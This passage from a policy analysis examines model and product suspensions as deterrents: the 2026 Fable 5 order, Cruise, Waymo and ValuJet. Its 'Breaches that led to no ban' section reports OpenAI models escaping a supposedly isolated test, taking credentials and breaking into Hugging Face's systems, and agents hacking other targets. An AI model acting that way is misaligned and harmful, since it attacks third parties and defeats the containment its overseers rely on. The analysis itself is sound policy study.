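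Critics with different views on licensing largely agreed that this order was a bad one. Transformer said that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but called the order "the worst version" of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after the release. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* opposes licensing but considered the order worse, since developers could not tell when or why the next one might come. Two former Commerce Department officials also objected. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, saw the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking," according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Alasdair Phillips-Robins wrote on X that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products" and that the administration should work with Congress on a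 law for dangerous models, Gizmodo reported.

The same evening, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It added that recalling models over narrow bypasses of their safeguards would essentially halt new releases across the industry, because every developer's safeguards can be bypassed this way.

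The best argument for the government is that no such statute existed. If officials really believed a dangerous model was in public hands and its developer would not act, an awkward export rule may have been their fastest tool. That argument is weaker for a punitive suspension, which can wait for an investigation.

### Where the users went

The order removed a model that had been on sale for three days and did not affect Anthropic's other models. Anthropic therefore lost much less than it would have under a firm-wide ban.

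Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 software developers who had used Fable 5 in those three days. Claude's coding tool can label code changes with the name of the model that helped write them, so Hua could track which models the developers used on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Fable 5 accounted for 82% of the group's labeled changes before the ban and less than 1% during it, while Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, accounted for 75% during the ban. Much of the displaced work therefore stayed with Anthropic, the company under the order. But the labels cover only work done with Claude, so these shares leave out anyone who moved to a competitor.

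After Fable 5 returned, it accounted for only 27% of the labeled changes. The ban may have changed users' habits, but the new classifier also interrupted more coding work. Anthropic had also announced that subscription plans would include Fable 5 only through July 7, after which subscribers would need usage credits.

Hua found no clear loss of output. The developers proposed an average of 4.8 changes a day, with or without a Claude label, before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 during the ban and 5.2 afterward. The share of changes that projects accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, but the difference was not statistically significant. The acceptance rate could easily miss a real loss, because more than 90% of changes were accepted anyway, and in a sample that Hua checked, developers had approved almost all of their own changes. Few people can have come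 to depend on the model in three days, and a 90-day ban on everything an AI developer sells could be much more disruptive.

Data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models, do include competitors. *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* (2026) gives these shares of its traffic:

| Week | Anthropic | Z.ai (GLM models) | DeepSeek | OpenAI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
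| June 2–8 | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 3.4% | 10.5% |
| June 9–15 | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 2.9% | 8.7% |
| June 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| June 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 4.5% | 7.3% |

Anthropic's share on OpenRouter in the last week of June was 3.1 percentage points lower than in the week of Fable 5's release, but only 1.5 points lower than in the week before it. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gained the most. It had just released a new model, GLM-5.2, which might have won those customers even without the ban. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so they probably switched more than Anthropic's customers as a whole.

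The main accounts of the episode give no figures for Anthropic's actual losses. The nearest substitute is a set of forecasts in FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). The ban did not change FutureSearch's forecast that Anthropic would reach about $93 billion in annualized revenue by May 2027. But it lowered the estimated chance that Anthropic would go public by then from 88% to 78%, and the pessimistic estimate of the company's market value from $750 billion to $627 billion. When the government lifted the ban, the pessimistic estimate recovered to about $720 billion. Anthropic went public on November 18, four weeks earlier than FutureSearch's central forecast during the ban.

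These are one forecaster's judgments, but they make sense given how little the order covered. In the deterrence formula, C was probably small for a company worth around $1 trillion. To deter a large developer, a regulator would have to make a ban on one model last much longer or extend it to the older models that customers fall back on.

Neither data set measures the disruption to customers. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to find every internal tool that might call the banned models, even indirectly, and to check a replacement against their contracts and data rules before switching. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. Gizmodo reported that the British prime minister asked for an exemption and President Trump refused.

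In *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*, Hengesbaugh recommended that companies plan for models becoming unavailable and consider spreading their work across several models. If many companies follow this advice, the next ban will hurt customers less and the developer more, but it will prevent less harm.

### Breaches that led to no ban

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing them with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test, whereas much of the press wrote that the models had gone rogue.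 They also think regulators pay too much attention to the terms of public release compared with how developers contain their models.

Besides the Hugging Face hack, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) hacked a target that Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* identifies only as "Germany's Wiki." Woodward and Rogoyski cite Meta's August announcement that its AI had hacked another company.

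The White House continued with a voluntary framework for testing models before release and presented it to companies in early August. According to Axios, the framework included no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release. Congress had passed no law on what counts as an incident or who should investigate one, and state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face. The European Union's AI Act does require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. Meanwhile, OpenAI released Astra, its first model to reach its highest threshold for cybersecurity risk.

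The difference in treatment has reasonable explanations. The Hugging Face breach happened during an internal test, so a preventive ban on deployment would not have stopped it. The reported damage was also far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. A fine or an order to isolate tests properly might have been more proportionate than a suspension.

A punitive suspension avoids the first obstacle because it can respond to a past failure wherever it occurred. But it requires a law that makes harm or fault the trigger, and an authority that learns of incidents. The US government had used a power triggered by foreigners' access to technology, which has little to do with harm or fault. Where developers have no duty to report incidents, regulators may never learn of the harm, which also lowers q, the chance that harm leads to a ban.

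The threat of suspension encourages developers to test carefully only if careful developers are less likely to be suspended, and nothing in these events suggests that they were. Anthropic says it had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours with outside groups and the government, but it still had to withdraw the model. OpenAI lost no right to deploy after its isolation failed.

According to the government, Anthropic could have avoided the ban by fixing or withdrawing the model when asked. That would be a crude version of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, with one day between persuasion and the ban, and it would teach developers to obey requests quickly. Some observers suspected instead that the order was connected to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had excluded the company from its contracts, but Sacks denied this. If other developers still believe the two were connected,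 they may learn to avoid quarrels with the government.

### Releases after the order

Officials hoped that other developers would take notice. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process, S&P Global reported. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the matter told Axios. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order might make OpenAI hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue, and Out of Control warned that companies would deliberately delay new models if such orders continued.

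Two weeks after the order, OpenAI released its next models more cautiously. It previewed them to the government and, at the government's request, gave them first to a small group of trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown, which did not name the company. OpenAI called this a short-term step toward broader availability within weeks. Axios reported that OpenAI also called the government's reviews unsustainable. Its later release of Astra suggests that the threat of a ban did not stop it from selling models with dangerous abilities, though the threat may have affected how it prepared them.

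Even the cautious June release is hard to attribute to the order, because the government directly asked for caution. Ten days before the order, the president had already set out a voluntary process in which developers could share models with the government up to 30 days before release. Staged releases also predated the order, since Anthropic was restricting access to an earlier Mythos model in April. Increasingly capable models gave developers their own reasons for caution. The Hugging Face breach and the August framework added more reasons to change later in the summer.

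Hua could estimate the ban's effect on Fable 5 users by comparing them with more than 8,900 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. No similar comparison is available for AI companies, because every large US company learned of the order at about the same time, and Chinese companies, which had less to fear from it, differ from them in too many other ways. Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies, such as dated records showing that managers postponed a release or added a test because they feared a ban.

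Even if the suspension were proven to have changed developers' behavior, that change might not be the one that matters for safety. The clearest changes after June were in how developers dealt with the government before a release. Anthropic had already notified officials about Fable 5 and let them test its safeguards, so more consultation will help only if officials raise their objections before launch.

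## Cruise and the loss of its California driverless permits

In October 2023, California suspended two permits that Cruise needed to operate driverless cars, after one of its cars dragged a woman along the street. Cruise, a San Francisco company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), ran a driverless taxi service. The case is a close precedent for suspending an AI developer's right to deploy after serious harm, because the product was an AI system, it had badly injured someone, and the company needed a permission that the state could withdraw. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business less than 14 months later, but Cruise had also been losing a lot of money before the accident, so the suspension may have been a lighter penalty than that outcome suggests.

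### The accident and the briefings

Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. It needed permits from both the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. In August 2023, after a Cruise car hit a fire truck, the DMV cut the number of driverless cars the company could run in the city from 300 to 150, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023).

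The fullest account of the later accident is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who had entered a crosswalk against the light. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, which braked hard but ran into her and stopped. The car should have stayed where it was, but its software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, so it tried to pull over out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet. The Nissan driver fled, and the police considered that driver most at fault.

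At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer told colleagues in the company's chat that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. More than 100 employees had heard this before Cruise first briefed officials at 10:05 a.m., and it appears as "the biggest issue" in notes from a preparatory meeting. But the employees who gave the briefings planned to play a 45-second video and wait for questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

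| Recipient | What Cruise provided on October 3 | What it provided later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency | A faulty showing of the video, then a full copy and a written report that omitted the dragging | A 10-day report that omitted the dragging and a 30-day report that included it |
| DMV | A showing of the video, probably faulty | The full video on October 13 |
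| CPUC | A phone call that left out the dragging | The full video on October 19, with a written account that still left out the dragging |
| Journalists | A clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman | A blog post on October 24 that disclosed the dragging |

In a fourth meeting that day, the video played without problems for the city's transport, police and fire officials. They noticed the second movement at once and asked to see it again. Two of the four Cruise employees in the room were watching the full video for the first time.

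Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Executives were preoccupied with correcting early news reports that their car had caused the accident. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. The firm considered it implausible that Cruise would hide from the DMV what it sent to NHTSA the same day. However, Cruise and GM had hired the firm, and it interviewed no regulators. It also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging.

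In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The record was the written report of October 3, which left out the dragging even though NHTSA required post-crash details. Quinn Emanuel had attributed such omissions to lawyers who misunderstood the requirement and left the reports mainly to a paralegal. The admission was part of a deal that let Cruise avoid prosecution if it kept its promises, so it doesn't settle what individual employees intended, but it makes the finding of no intent hard to accept for the company as a whole.

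### Safety and disclosure as grounds

On October 24, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to deploy and test driverless cars. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists two legal grounds for suspending each permit, one concerning safety and the other concerning what Cruise had said or failed to say.

| Permit | Safety ground | Disclosure ground |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployment | The cars' performance showed that they were not safe for public operation | Cruise had misrepresented safety information |
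| Driverless testing | The safety of people on public roads required an immediate suspension | An act or omission by Cruise made testing an unreasonable risk |

In its order, which Quinn Emanuel quotes, the DMV identified the omission as Cruise's failure on October 3 to disclose the pullover. It reasoned that this hindered its ability to judge the cars' safety in time. On this view, concealment is a safety problem because a regulator that cannot trust a company's accident reports doesn't know what else may be wrong with its product. The DMV also did not have to prove that Cruise intended to deceive anyone, so it could act on the nondisclosure within weeks, whereas prosecutors took more than a year on the question of intent.

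It is unclear whether Cruise would have kept its permits if it had been candid. The defect was real and could have hurt someone else, and the DMV had already cut the fleet after a less serious accident. But the DMV received the full video on October 13 and let the cars run for another 11 days. On October 16, a Cruise employee told colleagues in a message that a DMV official wanted to finish dealing with the accident before discussing Cruise's plans to expand. A week later, a political consultant relayed a message from the governor's office that the DMV was furious because it did not believe it had been shown the full video. This sequence suggests that Cruise would have faced a shorter or narrower ban if it had been candid, perhaps another cut to its fleet.

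This was formally a corrective order. It had no set length, and Cruise could still test with a safety driver. To get the permits back, Cruise had to answer eight requests. Five were for safety information, including an analysis of the accident's cause and proof that any fixes worked. Two were for explanations of why Cruise had not shared complete data at first and what it had changed since, and the last was for everything it had given NHTSA.

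By November 2, nine days after the order, Cruise had developed a software update that it said would have kept the car still. The update couldn't by itself resolve the complaint about disclosure, and the suspension lasted far longer than the DMV was likely to need to check the update. In June 2024, the CPUC's parallel suspension of Cruise's passenger permit still had no end date, according to NBC Bay Area's *CPUC orders Cruise to pay $112,500 in penalties*.

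The order covered both the dragging and Cruise's silence about it with a single open-ended ban, so other developers could not learn from it how much of the ban was for each. A regulator that wants companies to report accidents promptly would do better to state separately what concealment adds to the suspension.

### Small fines and a large ban

The DMV's order applied only in California, but within days Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere. It recalled 950 vehicles and cut 24% of its workforce in December. Eleven employees directly or indirectly involved in the briefings left. Coffee's worry that a penalty on a company may not reach the people who made the decisions therefore applies less here, although the layoffs also affected many employees who had nothing to do with the accident.

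The fines were small by comparison. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000 and eventually paid the maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and required at least two years of extra reporting and quarterly meetings. The criminal fine was $500,000, and the three-year agreement also required Cruise to run a safety compliance program. SFist (2024) reported that Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million and that state regulators had rejected calls for an independent investigation.

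The three government penalties add up to about $2.1 million. Insurance Journal's *California Regulators Suspend Recently Approved Robotaxi Service for Safety Reasons* (2023) reports that Cruise lost nearly $2 billion in 2022, so the penalties equaled less than half a day of its losses. Penalties that small could hardly have changed a decision about whether to conceal the dragging. The threat of losing the permits could have, but Quinn Emanuel's account suggests that nobody was weighing the consequences of concealment. Executives were focused on public relations, and many of them did not know what their colleagues had told the regulators. A rule requiring one named person to send each agency a complete account might have done more than a heavier penalty.

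### Why GM closed the business

Cruise returned to the road in 2024, beginning in Phoenix, but only with people behind the wheel. GM committed another $850 million to the company for the resumed tests, according to a headline in EVMagz. On December 10, 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would no longer fund robotaxi development, citing the considerable time and resources needed to expand the business and an increasingly competitive market. GM merged Cruise's technical staff with its own to work on driver assistance for personal cars, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

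There is a good case that GM would have closed the service even without the suspension. Cruise's revenue in 2022 was $106 million. From 2016 onward, it had more than $10 billion in operating losses and less than $500 million in revenue, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told analysts that deploying, maintaining and growing a robotaxi business would take "quite a bit of capital," as quoted in RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans* (2024). Ford and Volkswagen had shut down their self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without any ban. GM also kept investing in Cruise for months after the suspension, which it would not have done if the order had decided the service's future.

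But the suspension contributed to the reasons GM gave. Expansion needed more time partly because Cruise had lost more than a year of driverless service, along with much of its leadership. The market had become more competitive partly because Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, kept growing while Cruise's cars were off the road. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* describes the business as costly and "full of reputational pitfalls." Before the accident, GM had predicted $1 billion in revenue from Cruise by 2025, which the ban made unattainable.

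The suspension probably hastened a closure that high costs had already made plausible, though it is unclear by how much. Cruise had no overall profit to lose, so nearly all of the ban's cost to it (C in the deterrence formula) came from losing the customers, permits and lead over rivals that might one day have made the service profitable. A regulator can't easily estimate such a loss in advance. A suspension that would be an expensive interruption for a company with a patient owner could lead an owner who already has doubts to close the company.

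### Waymo, Baidu and the lessons for rivals

The Cruise suspension did not deter its main rival, Waymo, which expanded rapidly after Cruise left the market. In a paper on autonomous vehicles, the California State Assembly describes Waymo as the only autonomous vehicle company with a deployment permit and says it has driven 61.5 million miles since 2023. By the time the DMV enlarged its permitted area in November 2025, Waymo was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, it told CBS News. The CPUC (2026) approved a filing on Waymo's expanded service in August 2026.

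It is less clear whether Cruise's loss of its permits made Waymo more careful. In May 2026 Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways after its cars had driven into closed construction zones. Federal records showed 13 such incidents, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, and Waymo recalled almost 4,000 vehicles. Tolomia (2026), in *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*, also reported pauses because of flooding and severe weather. Having seen Cruise lose its permits, Waymo might well have chosen to stop its cars before a regulator did. However, the DMV later referred to a "prior restriction" after incidents on May 18, so the freeway pause may not have been entirely voluntary.

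Waymo resumed freeway rides in late July, and the problem returned. On November 5 three of its cars drove into a construction closure near Burlingame, and a day later another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that on November 11 the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an imminent hazard and barred them from every freeway in the state. The ban lasts until Waymo proves that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV has given no timeline, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

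Like Cruise, Waymo went further than the order required, pausing freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). But Waymo still provides more than half a million passenger trips a week on ordinary streets, whereas Cruise could not run any driverless cars in California.

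The ban's narrower scope fits the more limited danger. Waymo also reported no injuries or collisions in the Burlingame incident, and the DMV's published reasons do not accuse it of hiding anything. If openness helped Waymo keep the rest of its service, other companies have a reason to be open too, which a regulator should want. But Waymo may also have become too large to suspend completely. A complete ban would have left far more people without rides in 2026 than the Cruise suspension did in 2023, which could make a regulator hesitate, as judges did in Coffee's account.

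The episode is mixed evidence of deterrence at best. Waymo knew what had happened to Cruise and had just lost two months of its own freeway service, yet its cars repeated the same kind of mistake. Perhaps the problem was technically hard, in which case a stronger threat would have delayed the return to freeways without solving the problem any sooner. Waymo's prompt recall also doesn't prove that the Cruise case improved accident reporting. NHTSA already required crash reports, and California adopted broader reporting rules in April 2026, according to Sierra Daily News. A fair test would compare how complete companies' reports were before and after October 2023, rather than the number of reports, which also rises with miles driven.

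In China, a failure at one company led the authorities to restrict all robotaxi companies. About 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in the streets of Wuhan on March 31, 2026, stranding some passengers in fast-moving traffic. The authorities then suspended new robotaxi licenses and barred companies from expanding their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). EVwire's *China suspends robotaxi permits after Baidu Apollo Go outage in Wuhan* reported that they also suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan during the investigation.

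Two competitors, Pony.ai and WeRide, kept their existing services, according to CarExpert, but the freeze stopped their growth too. The freeze may be sensible if all the companies' systems could fail in the same way. It works poorly as a punishment, because a careful company gains less from its care if a rival's failure can halt its expansion. CarExpert also reports that a similar stoppage in late 2024 had already led to a suspension. If so, that experience did not prevent a second failure at Baidu.

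### Uber in Arizona and Tesla in California

The Uber case involved a death but no comparable dispute about disclosure. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber halted its self-driving tests in every city, and eight days after the crash Governor Doug Ducey suspended its permission to test in Arizona, which had attracted the company with light regulation. Uber closed its Arizona program in May, resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, and sold its self-driving unit two years later. Arizona had no say over when Uber was ready to drive in other states. The unit's high costs, like Cruise's, make it hard to attribute the sale to the suspension.

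Tesla kept its licenses by correcting the violation. In November 2023, the DMV accused it of misleading customers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability," since the cars could not drive themselves. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days each. The DMV accepted the judge's finding in December but reduced the penalty, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently withheld the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the term "Autopilot" or lose its dealer license for 30 days.

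The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla stopped using the term in its California marketing and that the DMV confirmed on February 17, 2026, that it would not impose a suspension. Tesla still sued to overturn the ruling, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

This is close to how Ayres and Braithwaite expected a license suspension to work, as a threat that makes a company obey a specific order. The threat succeeded after more than two years of proceedings had produced only a partial change, Tesla's relabeling of the other feature as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)." But dropping a word from advertisements costs much less than delaying a product, so the case doesn't show that a 30-day ban would persuade a developer to postpone a valuable release. The process was also slow,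 because the fixed 30-day penalty against Tesla required a hearing and came more than four years after the advertising began. The DMV stopped Cruise 22 days after an accident by using its power to suspend immediately.

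## ValuJet and the grounding of an airline

In June 1996 ValuJet, a low-fare airline based in Atlanta, stopped flying at the FAA's request, five weeks after one of its planes crashed and killed 110 people. Like Cruise, it had to satisfy its regulators before it could carry passengers again, but it succeeded where Cruise did not and was flying again after 104 days. The airline never had another fatal crash, but this is weaker evidence for the suspension than it sounds. The FAA had also known about many of ValuJet's problems for months before the accident.

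### Two permissions to fly

A US airline needs two permissions. The Department of Transportation's *Order 96-9-36* (1996) explains that the department must find the airline "fit, willing, and able" to provide its service. This means the airline has competent managers and enough money and is likely to obey the law. The FAA separately issues an air carrier certificate to an airline that can operate and maintain its planes safely. The certificate comes with operations specifications, which cover things like the airports and planes the airline may use.

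When an airline breaks safety rules, the FAA can fine it, or suspend or revoke its certificate. An airline can usually keep flying while it appeals, but an emergency order takes effect immediately. In September 1996, the FAA used an emergency order against Rich International Airways within days of inspecting its facility and records, and barred it from flying until it could show that it complied with the rules (FAA, 1996).

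The FAA can also ask an airline to stop flying, as it did with ValuJet. An agreed halt avoids an appeal, and the two sides can write the conditions for return into a consent order. The airline's consent is only partly voluntary, since it knows the FAA could issue an emergency order instead. To resume flying, the airline also needs a new finding of fitness from the Department of Transportation, so even an agreed halt leads to a second review.

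### Warnings before the crash

ValuJet began flying in October 1993 and had 51 planes less than three years later. It contracted out much of its maintenance and training. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found that the FAA's supervision had not kept up with ValuJet's growth. According to the NTSB's *ValuJet592 Accident Report* (1997, in an FAA copy dated 2022), ValuJet was training about 40 pilots a month by August 1995, and testing them took up almost all of one FAA inspector's time. The head of the FAA's Atlanta office asked for more inspectors, but his superiors refused because he had enough under a staffing model that ignored rapid growth. The lead inspector for flight operations thought he had no right to ask ValuJet to slow down while it was meeting every requirement.

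The FAA had many warnings about ValuJet before the crash. Senator William Cohen said at a hearing, published as the House Subcommittee on Aviation's *Aviation Safety* (1996), that an FAA inspector had found in September 1994 that a ValuJet plane had made 148 flights while unfit to fly. A national inspection in 1995 produced 58 findings. On February 14, 1996, staff at FAA headquarters reported 46 violations since 1993, 20 of them still open. They recommended considering immediate recertification, which would have made ValuJet prove again that it deserved its certificate. The Atlanta office heard about the main concerns but did not see the report until after the crash. A manager said he had delivered the report himself to the deputy director of flight standards, but the deputy director testified that he had not known about it.

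The FAA did take milder steps. On February 22 it began 120 days of extra inspections. A week later it wrote to ValuJet that its culture might conflict with safety, and it put fixed lists of ValuJet's airports and planes into the operations specifications, which made it harder for the airline to add more without the agency's approval.

By May 1 the FAA had carried out 306 of these extra inspections. None took place at SabreTech, the Miami repair company that would soon prepare the fatal cargo, or at ValuJet's other heavy-maintenance contractors. An inspector had tried to visit SabreTech in January, but he was called away after a few hours to deal with a problem at another contractor. The FAA made 1,471 maintenance-related inspections of ValuJet between its certification and the crash. Research on corporate crime supports regular inspections, but this case suggests that choosing the riskiest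 sites to inspect matters more than the number of inspections.

### The crash and the FAA's reversal

On May 11, 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 left Miami for Atlanta with chemical oxygen generators in its forward cargo hold. These canisters supply passengers' oxygen masks and get very hot in use. SabreTech had removed them from other ValuJet planes and sent them for shipment without safety caps or proper packing and labels. At least one went off and started a fire, and the plane crashed in the Everglades minutes after takeoff.

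The NTSB blamed SabreTech for how it prepared the canisters, ValuJet for failing to supervise SabreTech, and the FAA for inadequate oversight of ValuJet's maintenance. It also concluded that the plane would probably not have crashed if the FAA had followed a 1988 recommendation to require smoke detectors and fire extinguishing systems in such cargo holds. Basing a penalty strictly on harm would have required dividing responsibility among three organizations, one of which was the regulator. The FAA avoided this problem by grounding ValuJet for deficiencies in its operations, more than a year before the NTSB finished its investigation.

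Officials had insisted after the crash that ValuJet was safe. David Hinson, the head of the FAA, told the chairman of the House transportation committee the same thing as late as June 11. Six days later he announced that inspectors had found serious deficiencies. "We asked them to cease operations and they agreed to do so," he said, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *ValuJet Grounds All Planes* (1996).

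At the June 25 hearing, the committee's chairman, Bud Shuster, suspected political motives because the grounding had followed a meeting at the White House. He also asked why the FAA had not fined the airline instead. Another member, James Oberstar, noted that at least 13 of the 34 incidents listed in the consent order had happened before the crash. Hinson explained that the agency had just done about 2,000 inspections in 30 days.

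The extra inspections probably revealed a lot, but the February report had already given the FAA reason to reconsider ValuJet's certificate. The crash seems to have changed how strictly the FAA judged the airline more than it changed the airline. That weakens deterrence, because other airlines could conclude that the FAA grounds a careless company only if it is unlucky enough to have a disaster.

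### The way back

The consent order required ValuJet to stop flying until the FAA found it qualified. ValuJet also paid $2 million, which the order described as covering the FAA's costs and not as a punishment. The order was therefore corrective, like the one against Cruise.

The FAA made ValuJet rewrite its maintenance program, hire more managers, retrain and retest all its pilots, and use far fewer contractors. Inspectors checked the records of every plane before it returned to service. ValuJet's DC-9s had come in 11 different configurations, and at first the airline could fly only one configuration.

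ValuJet hoped to resume flights within 30 days, and the FAA suggested that 45 might be more realistic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ValuJet Unlikely to Fly Soon*. The airline got its certificate back after 72 days, on August 29, and resumed flights a month later.

The flight attendants' union wanted the Department of Transportation to keep ValuJet grounded until its president, Lewis Jordan, and its chairman, Robert Priddy, had left. The department let them stay. It held them responsible for the airline's past problems but credited them with correcting those problems, including in ways the FAA had not required. It contrasted them with Frank Lorenzo, whose new airline it had rejected in 1994 because safety had worsened at his previous airlines and he could not name anything he had done to improve it.

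One objector wanted the department to refuse permission as an example to other airlines, especially low-fare ones. Deterrence was not part of the department's fitness test, under which it judged whether ValuJet would be safe and law-abiding in the future.

The department attributed ValuJet's past problems largely to its rapid growth, so it limited the returning airline to 15 planes. ValuJet restarted on September 30 with up to nine. In December the FAA refused to let it expand service from Atlanta to Dallas/Fort Worth and two Florida cities, according to CNNfn's *ValuJet expansion halted* (1996). Limiting growth may have been a better remedy than the grounding, because it addressed the cause of the trouble while letting the airline earn money.

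### Who paid for the halt

Lopez, writing for FlightGlobal, reported that the FAA's halt idled 4,000 workers and that McDonnell Douglas risked losing the first customer for its new MD-95. Walker reported for the same outlet that ValuJet had already halved its schedule after the crash. The halt therefore removed only the remaining half, and part of the penalty had already come from the market.

By late August ValuJet's shares had nearly tripled from their low in mid-June. In CNNfn's *ValuJet plots return* (1996), Jordan credited the company's strong finances and said most small start-up airlines could not have survived such a shutdown. A regulator that bases the length of a suspension only on how serious the offense was will therefore punish poorer companies much more severely.

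ValuJet's passengers could switch to another airline, drive or stay at home. It's unclear how many chose each, although CNNfn noted that ValuJet had lost ground to competitors. At the hearing, subcommittee chairman John Duncan warned that excessive regulation could raise fares and push travelers onto the roads. He said that US aviation accidents had killed a little over 12,000 people since the Wright brothers, and that highway accidents killed almost as many every four months. In the formula for harm avoided, anyone who drove instead counts as having switched to a riskier supplier.

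### Was the airline safer afterward?

In 1997 ValuJet merged with the parent of AirTran Airways, a smaller Florida airline, and took the AirTran name. The new name helped the company distance itself from the crash, but the ban had already ended, so the change was not an attempt to evade it. Southwest Airlines bought the company in 2011.

The absence of another fatal crash is some evidence that the FAA succeeded, but a dangerous airline could also go a decade without one. The NTSB's chairman told the House hearing that scheduled US airlines had one fatal accident for every 4.1 million flights in 1995. A hypothetical airline with 500 flights a day would make about 1.8 million flights in a decade. At the 1995 rate, it would have a 64% chance of avoiding a fatal crash in that time. At three times that rate, its chance would still be about 26%.

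Comparing more frequent events, such as maintenance errors or emergency landings, before and after the halt would give better evidence. It would still be hard to separate the effect of the halt from the effects of the other changes that came with it. ValuJet returned with a smaller and simpler fleet, and the FAA promised special oversight by additional inspectors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ValuJet May Be Back in the Air Next Week*. The FAA could have required all of this without stopping every flight, though ValuJet might have cooperated less.

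The halt also did nothing about the danger that had killed the passengers of Flight 592, which could have arisen at other airlines. The FAA dealt with that through general rules, banning oxygen generators from the cargo holds of commercial flights within two weeks of the crash and later requiring fire detection and suppression systems. Airlines had installed these systems in more than 3,400 planes by March 2001, at a cost of $300 million, according to AviationPros' *ValuJet Crash Spur Safety Changes*.

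### Other airlines and other bans

There is little sign that the grounding made other low-cost airlines more careful. That same week, Kiwi International agreed to cut its flights by 25% because of deficient pilot records, a problem that had already grounded it twice. Two groundings of its own had not made Kiwi keep proper records, so ValuJet's was unlikely to. Rich International failed its inspection less than three months after ValuJet stopped flying. But both findings may reflect tougher inspections, and airlines that quietly improved would not have made the news.

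The FAA also required all airlines to list their main maintenance contractors and to audit new ones before using them. Any later improvement in how airlines supervised contractors could have come from these rules, even without the example of ValuJet.

More cases would help researchers estimate the risk that a careless airline will be grounded. The Department of Transportation's order, the House hearing and the Rich order together mention at least six groundings of US airlines between roughly the end of 1994 and September 1996: Kiwi, Express One, ValuJet, Rich and two airlines that Cohen did not name. There may have been others, because the documents mention groundings only as examples. A count of formal suspensions and revocations could also miss halts that the airline agreed to, like ValuJet's. Researchers would then have to compare the number of groundings with the number of airlines that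 committed serious violations, including those that nobody caught.

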